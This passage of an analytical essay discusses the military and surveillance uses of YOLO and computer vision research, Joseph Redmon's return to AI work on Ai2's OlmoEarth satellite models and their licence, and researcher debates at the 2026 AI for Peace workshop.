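Some uses of YOLO in war zones save lives. Vivoli, Bertini and Capineri (2024), in *Deep Learning-Based Real-Time Detection of Surface Landmines Using Optical Imaging*, used YOLOv8 in a demining robot to find two common types of surface mine. Their system processed two images a second on a mobile device and missed at most 1.6% of the mines. That speed is enough for a slow robot, but missing even a few mines is serious, and a camera cannot see buried ones. The application is also not purely humanitarian, because an army can use the same tool to clear a path for an attack.

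Mine clearance is an easy case, because few people object to it. The harder challenge to Redmon's position is that killing in war is sometimes justified. Russia invaded Ukraine and has far more soldiers. The Ukrainian military aims to replace its soldiers in combat with machines, which Bondar describes as a necessity for a smaller army. Ukraine also trains detectors to recognise incoming attack drones so that it can shoot them down. On this view, a researcher who regards every military use as harmful overlooks the people whom a defending army protects, and if researchers in democracies boycott military work, those countries could be worse armed than their attackers.

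This objection is persuasive against a blanket rule, because a detector's presence in a weapon does not by itself make the detector's effect bad. Someone convinced by the objection has a reason to help a particular army, under that army's control, as long as its cause is just.

It does much less to justify releasing a detector to everyone. Redmon's licence could not favour defenders. Ukrainian developers now use YOLO, and a Russian drone that has attacked civilians reportedly uses it too. Ukraine does not release its military models to everyone. Companies train them on government computers, and the data never leaves those machines. Developers encrypt the finished software so that Russians who capture a drone cannot easily copy it. Both sides have equal access to the underlying open-source models.

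An army with a just cause can also make mistakes about who is a target. In November 2026, Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* reported that researchers at the American company Vals AI had found leading AI systems marking civilians, medical staff and ambulances as targets. The researchers gave the systems written instructions and a computer-generated image, so the result does not directly apply to a detector like YOLO on a drone. But a defending army that relies on automatic recognition runs the same kind of risk, and its operators have less time to catch errors as machines do more of the work.

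### How much computer vision serves surveillance

Redmon was also concerned about privacy, and two studies of how much computer-vision research serves surveillance seem to contradict each other. Kalluri and colleagues analysed more than 19,000 research papers and more than 23,000 patents that drew on them in *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (*Nature*, 2025). They read 100 of the papers closely and found that 90% extracted data about humans. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had earlier put the share of computer-vision papers devoted to visual surveillance at under 10%, in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations* (2022).

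Chance cannot explain a gap this wide, because if the 100 papers were a random sample, the true share would very likely lie between about 83% and 94%. The two groups counted different things. CSET's researchers counted papers on particular tasks useful for watching people, such as recognising faces, counting crowds and following a person from one camera to the next. Kalluri and colleagues counted papers whose methods drew information from images of people, their bodies or the spaces they live in, whatever the stated purpose.

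Kalluri and colleagues' definition of surveillance research would probably include the 2015 YOLO paper, because people were among the objects that the first version detected. CSET's definition probably would not, because general object detection is not a surveillance task. Yet the operator of a camera network can use YOLO to detect passers-by.

Redmon worried about what others do with general tools, and a count of papers on surveillance tasks misses most of those tools. The broader count includes too much, since it covers research on helping cars avoid pedestrians as well as research on police cameras. The 90% figure is therefore best read as the share of research that somebody could use to watch people, and the 10% figure as an upper limit on the share that openly aims at something close to that. The 90% figure also supports the replaceability argument, because if nine in ten papers already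 handle data about people, one author's absence will hardly reduce the supply of such research.

Technology companies showed some collective restraint on facial recognition, Redmon's example, within four months of his tweet. In June 2020, as Clark reported, IBM said it no longer sold general-purpose facial recognition software, Amazon suspended police use of its system for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a federal law governed it. Clark attributed the change to the political moment and to several years of research on bias, beginning with the *Gender Shades* project, which had found harmful biases in commercial systems. So researchers had helped bring about the restraint, mainly by studying the harm and publishing the results.

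The restraint was partial, and Clark wondered which companies would take the business instead. Like Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, the restraint depended on companies that could turn customers away.

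## Redmon's return to AI research and the 2026 talk

Redmon has since returned to AI research and is now a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle that tries to choose who uses its models. Microsoft's late co-founder Paul Allen set up the institute in 2014. Redmon works there on OlmoEarth, a family of models that interpret satellite images. Ali Farhadi, Redmon's former doctoral adviser, was Ai2's chief executive when it released the models on 4 November 2025.

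Redmon's website gives no starting date, but Redmon was back in AI research by November 2025 at the latest, and probably well before that. Redmon spoke as an Ai2 researcher in The AI Economy's *Ai2 Launches OlmoEarth, an Open AI Platform for Earth Monitoring*, published at the release, and traced the work to an Ai2 project called Earth Systems that launched in 2024. Goldman (2025), in *Inside the new open source AI that helps anyone track a changing planet*, reported that OlmoEarth began earlier in 2025. The scientific paper credits Redmon as an equal contributor on the modelling team, work that must have taken some months.

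### What OlmoEarth takes in and how it learns

OlmoEarth is a foundation model, which is trained once on a broad collection of data and which other people then adapt to particular tasks. Herzog, Bastani and colleagues (2025) trained it on radar images from the Sentinel-1 satellites, optical images from Sentinel-2 and Landsat-8, and six existing maps of such things as crops, land cover and tree height. CVPR published their paper, *OlmoEarth*, in 2026.

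Each of the 285,288 training samples covers a square 2.56 kilometres on a side, or 256 by 256 pixels at ten metres per pixel, with up to twelve monthly images from one year. Squares picked at random would have been mostly water and forest, and as Redmon told The AI Economy, "if you've seen one ocean tile, you've seen all of the ocean tiles." The team instead listed 120 kinds of feature on OpenStreetMap, from roads to geothermal power plants, and drew up to 10,000 squares for each kind.

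The program cuts the images into patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers. During training it hides some tokens, and the network has to predict them from the others. Hiding patches at random makes this too easy with satellite data, because a hidden piece of forest in June looks much like the same forest in July. Herzog and colleagues therefore often hide a whole group of channels, so that the network might receive only radar data and have to predict the optical image.

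They also had to decide what the network should predict. Networks that predict raw pixels train reliably but learn limited features. Networks that predict the output of a second network, which is also learning, do better, but they can collapse. When this happens, the second network produces nearly the same output for every patch, so the predictions are correct but useless. OlmoEarth's targets come from a fixed random projection. The program multiplies the pixel values *x* of a patch by a table of random numbers *W* to get the target *t* = *Wx*. *W* never changes during training, so the network can't make its task easier by altering the targets.

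The program scores a prediction by measuring its similarity to the correct target and to the targets of other patches, then converting the similarities into probabilities. The loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability assigned to the correct target. It is 0.22 when *p* is 0.8 and 2.30 when *p* is 0.1. Herzog and colleagues compare targets only within the same group of channels, because any network can tell a radar patch from an optical one. A second, smaller term in the loss pushes the network to produce similar overall summaries of the same place when different parts of it are hidden.

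The network also has to predict the maps, but it never receives them as input. Maps go out of date, and many users want to detect changes that an old map wouldn't show.

Herzog and colleagues compared their own model, OlmoEarth, with twelve other foundation models. It did best on 15 of 24 tasks when they left the models unchanged, and on 19 of 29 when they fine-tuned the models by training them further for each task. The second figure may slightly overstate OlmoEarth's advantage, because the team was testing its own model and lacked the computing power to fine-tune some of the larger ones on tasks from partner organisations.

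Those partners use the models for conservation and food security. In *Democratizing AI for conservation* (Kidangoor, 2026), Ai2's Ted Schmitt says that the ecologists who run Global Mangrove Watch used to spend 80–90% of their time preparing data. Goldman reports 97% accuracy in early tests on mangroves, with half the processing time. The International Food Policy Research Institute is making crop maps in Kenya, where officials previously got new ones about every five years. Another model estimates how dry a forest is, which rangers otherwise measure by collecting sticks and weighing them before and after drying.

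### The licence and who gets access

Earth observation is also dual-use, although it threatens privacy much less than YOLO does. OlmoEarth works at ten metres per pixel, so a car is smaller than one pixel and the models cannot track individual people. Ships are easier to see, since a 150-metre vessel is about fifteen pixels long. Ai2's launch announcement, *OlmoEarth* (2025), recommends the models for monitoring coastal infrastructure and for detecting vessels to support maritime safety and the enforcement of fishing rules. A navy planning an attack would want to find the same ships and harbours.

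Ai2 wrote its own licence for the models, the OlmoEarth Artifact License. Jimmy Guerrero of Voxel51, which makes tools for visual data, describes it as barring use by the military and by extractive industries such as mining and oil. The code in Ai2's *A library for developing earth system foundation models* is under the same licence as the trained weights. On the download page for the largest model, *OlmoEarth-v1-Large*, Ai2 says users should also follow its Responsible Use Guidelines.

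Guerrero mentions no ban on surveillance. A general ban would be odd, because looking for illegal fishing boats is surveillance, and Ai2 encourages it. Even the military ban may be hard to apply at sea, where in many countries the navy or an armed coast guard polices fishing.

Still, OlmoEarth's licence is much stricter than Redmon's old Darknet licence, which permitted everything, including military use of YOLO. An army that used OlmoEarth would apparently breach its terms, and Ai2 would have grounds to object. A company that sells openly to governments, or has lawyers who read licences, might well avoid the model.

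The restriction does little against anyone willing to ignore it. People can download the weights, and Ai2 has no obvious way to find out what they do with them. A Russian attack-drone maker is unlikely to worry about a lawsuit from Ai2. Ai2 also released the training data under CC BY 4.0, which allows use for any purpose and requires little more than credit. A capable team could use that data and the published method to train a similar model. According to Guerrero, training the Base model in version 1.2 takes about 1,012 GPU-hours, or a little over five days on a server with eight GPUs.

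Ai2 has more control over the OlmoEarth Platform, an online service for labelling data, fine-tuning the models and running them without writing code. Organisations sign up for partner access, and Ai2 gives priority to work that matches its mission. But this control mostly affects users who lack engineers. Ai2's *The OlmoEarth Platform* (2026) says that organisations with strong engineering teams need only an open model, and armed forces and their suppliers have such teams.

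Redmon presented the permanence of the release as an advantage, telling The AI Economy that if Ai2 disappeared, its partners could keep running the models on their own machines. This gives a small charity good reason to trust the software, but the same permanence made it impossible to take YOLO back.

### A reversal or a narrower choice

Redmon said in 2020 that they had stopped "CV research". Taken literally, that statement means Redmon has reversed the decision, because OlmoEarth is computer vision work and was published at a computer vision conference. But the reasons Redmon gave in 2020 were warfare and privacy, and by that measure the new work looks more like a narrowing of the decision than a reversal. Even in the YOLOv3 paper, Redmon had approved of counting zebras.

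Some people in the 2020 thread had suggested such a restriction, but it does little good if the method works just as well on a drone. This is less of a problem for OlmoEarth than it was for YOLO. Herzog and colleagues say that their fixed random targets may be too simple for ordinary photographs, and they designed the masking around the repetitiveness of satellite data. Someone could still adapt parts of the method to other images, but OlmoEarth isn't a ready-made detector for whatever a user wants to find.

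Redmon has not publicly described the return as a narrowing. They gave The AI Economy a practical reason: more nonprofits wanted models than Ai2 had time to build, so the team made a tool that would let those organisations build their own. The published interview does not mention the 2020 decision.

### The keynote in Rio de Janeiro

Redmon returned to the subject of military AI on 26 April 2026, at the AI for Peace workshop in Rio de Janeiro. The workshop was part of ICLR, another of the largest machine-learning conferences. Its programme lists Redmon's 35-minute talk, *The Real AI Alignment Problem*, as the opening keynote. Redmon writes that the talk "summarizes a lot of thinking and investigation" from the period after they left research. They say they were "approximately parroting the thoughts of much smarter people" and that the talk touches only lightly on many topics that deserve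 more study. Redmon's description does not cover the talk's argument.

Redmon also sat on the closing panel, which discussed how the scientific community should organise and respond. They later called it "super important" to hold such discussions at a large conference.

The organisers had made a similar point when they announced the event. According to the AI for Peace Workshop (2025), the main machine-learning conferences had no formal space where researchers could discuss the weaponisation of their own research, and many researchers did not know how armed forces might use it. The organisers proposed to learn from nuclear physics and genetics, which have argued about these questions for longer. This puts the work of thinking about consequences back on the researchers, whereas Roger Grosse had wanted specialists to do it. (Grosse now also works at the AI company Anthropic, according to the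 programme committee list of the *San Diego Alignment Workshop* (2025).)

### Military money for basic research

After Redmon's keynote, David Gray Widder, who studies the ties between universities and the military, gave one titled *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*. Scientists usually call research basic when they do it without a particular use in mind, and many feel that this separates them from whatever use somebody later finds. In 2024, Widder and colleagues tested this idea by reading calls for grant proposals that the US Department of Defense issued between 2007 and 2023.

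According to *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026), Widder and colleagues found that some calls for basic research included "long-term relationships between university researchers and the DoD" or the training of students "for the defense workforce" in their criteria. They concluded that the "basic research" label gives scientists moral cover while still enlisting them in a military agenda.

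Calls for proposals show what a funder hopes to get, which undermines the claim that a basic-research grant comes without a purpose. This applies to YOLO, which the Office of Naval Research helped fund. But the calls don't show that any given project ended up in a weapon, and a scientist may take the money and produce nothing the military can use.

### Researchers as implicated subjects

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, who work at the Université de Montréal and the AI institute Mila, presented their own paper at the workshop. They borrow the term "implicated subject" from Michael Rothberg's 2019 work. Implicated subjects contribute to or benefit from a harmful system that they neither started nor control, "without being themselves direct agents of harm". Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia argue that AI researchers fit this description because their published methods go into weapons and they receive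 grants, high salaries, travel and status from a field that has depended on military money since the 1960s.

Rothberg uses the term to describe a position, not to accuse anyone. He also allows that one person can be close to the victims of one injustice and to the perpetrators of another. Redmon before 2020 fits the term well, because he built a widely used tool with partial Navy funding, became well known for it, and had no say in how armies used it.

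Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia want researchers to begin by admitting their position and making room to discuss it at universities and conferences. They recommend refusing military funding where possible and seeking money instead from civilian science agencies, professional societies and trustworthy foundations. Researchers who cannot refuse should examine how their work serves military aims and consider "possible ways to sabotage them through collective direct action". This proposal is much more radical than anything Redmon said in 2020. They also recommend unions, petitions, strikes, whistleblowing and support for groups such as the Stop Killer Robots campaign. They ask more of tenured professors than of students, and acknowledge that international students may face extra risks.

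Whether the idea of implication answers the claim that individuals are powerless depends on what the claim is meant to excuse. It is a good reply to a researcher who says, "The weapon would exist without me, so I bear no responsibility," because implication rests on contributing and benefiting, and a person can do both without making the decisive difference. For example, someone who accepts a share of stolen money is not blameless just because another person would have taken it.

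A researcher may instead say, "I accept that I'm involved, but nothing I do will change the outcome." Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia have a weaker answer to this objection. They maintain that individual researchers have real leverage, even though they rarely have a say in decisions about attacks, and urge them to act both individually and collectively. But the successes they cite are collective ones, by the Google employees who opposed Project Maven and the Microsoft workers whose campaign, they write, helped force the company to reduce its ties with the Israeli military. Both groups could press an employer to give up a contract, but an army can download free software without one. They also report that Google signed a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government and military several years after Maven, so the effects of a successful protest may not last.

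The account has other gaps. Almost everyone in a rich country contributes to or benefits from some harmful system, and the paper leaves each researcher to work out how much more someone who builds a detector owes than, say, a taxpayer. It also does not discuss a country defending itself, where refusing to help an army may lead to deaths as well.

The paper fairly describes the limits of a lone refusal like Redmon's. Redmon personally stopped contributing, but the code, the funding and the incentives remained. Joining a workshop panel on how scientists might organise is closer to what Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia have in mind, although it is still far less than a strike.

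### Early-career researchers and the next workshop

Researchers at the start of their careers have the least power to change any of this. *The implicated scientist* makes allowances for them, and *Abstracted Away*, the August 2026 paper by early-career researchers Vyoma Raman, Isabel Gallegos and Neha Srivathsa, describes the problem from their perspective. The three recorded 16 hours of their conversations over six months and analysed the notes for common themes. When they raised military and surveillance uses of computer vision, senior colleagues encouraged them to build "ethical" versions of the same technologies. The three took this advice to mean that their colleagues considered the technologies inevitable, which is a form of the replaceability argument. Some colleagues also warned them against becoming merely the "ethics person" in their area.

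The paper calls keeping an emotional distance from one's work in order to tolerate its harms "affect abstraction". Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa recommend treating unease as possible evidence of a real harm, though it can be mistaken, and acting together because this lowers the risk and isolation of objecting. Their case for collective action is more modest than Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia's and easier to defend, since it can be true even if no company changes its plans.

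AI for Peace is also on the 2026 workshop programme of NeurIPS, the conference whose rule on broader impact statements had prompted Redmon's tweet. *AI for Peace*, the workshop listing by Garcia, Impett and colleagues, includes among the organisers Volokhova and Pier Luigi Dovesi, who both spoke in Rio.
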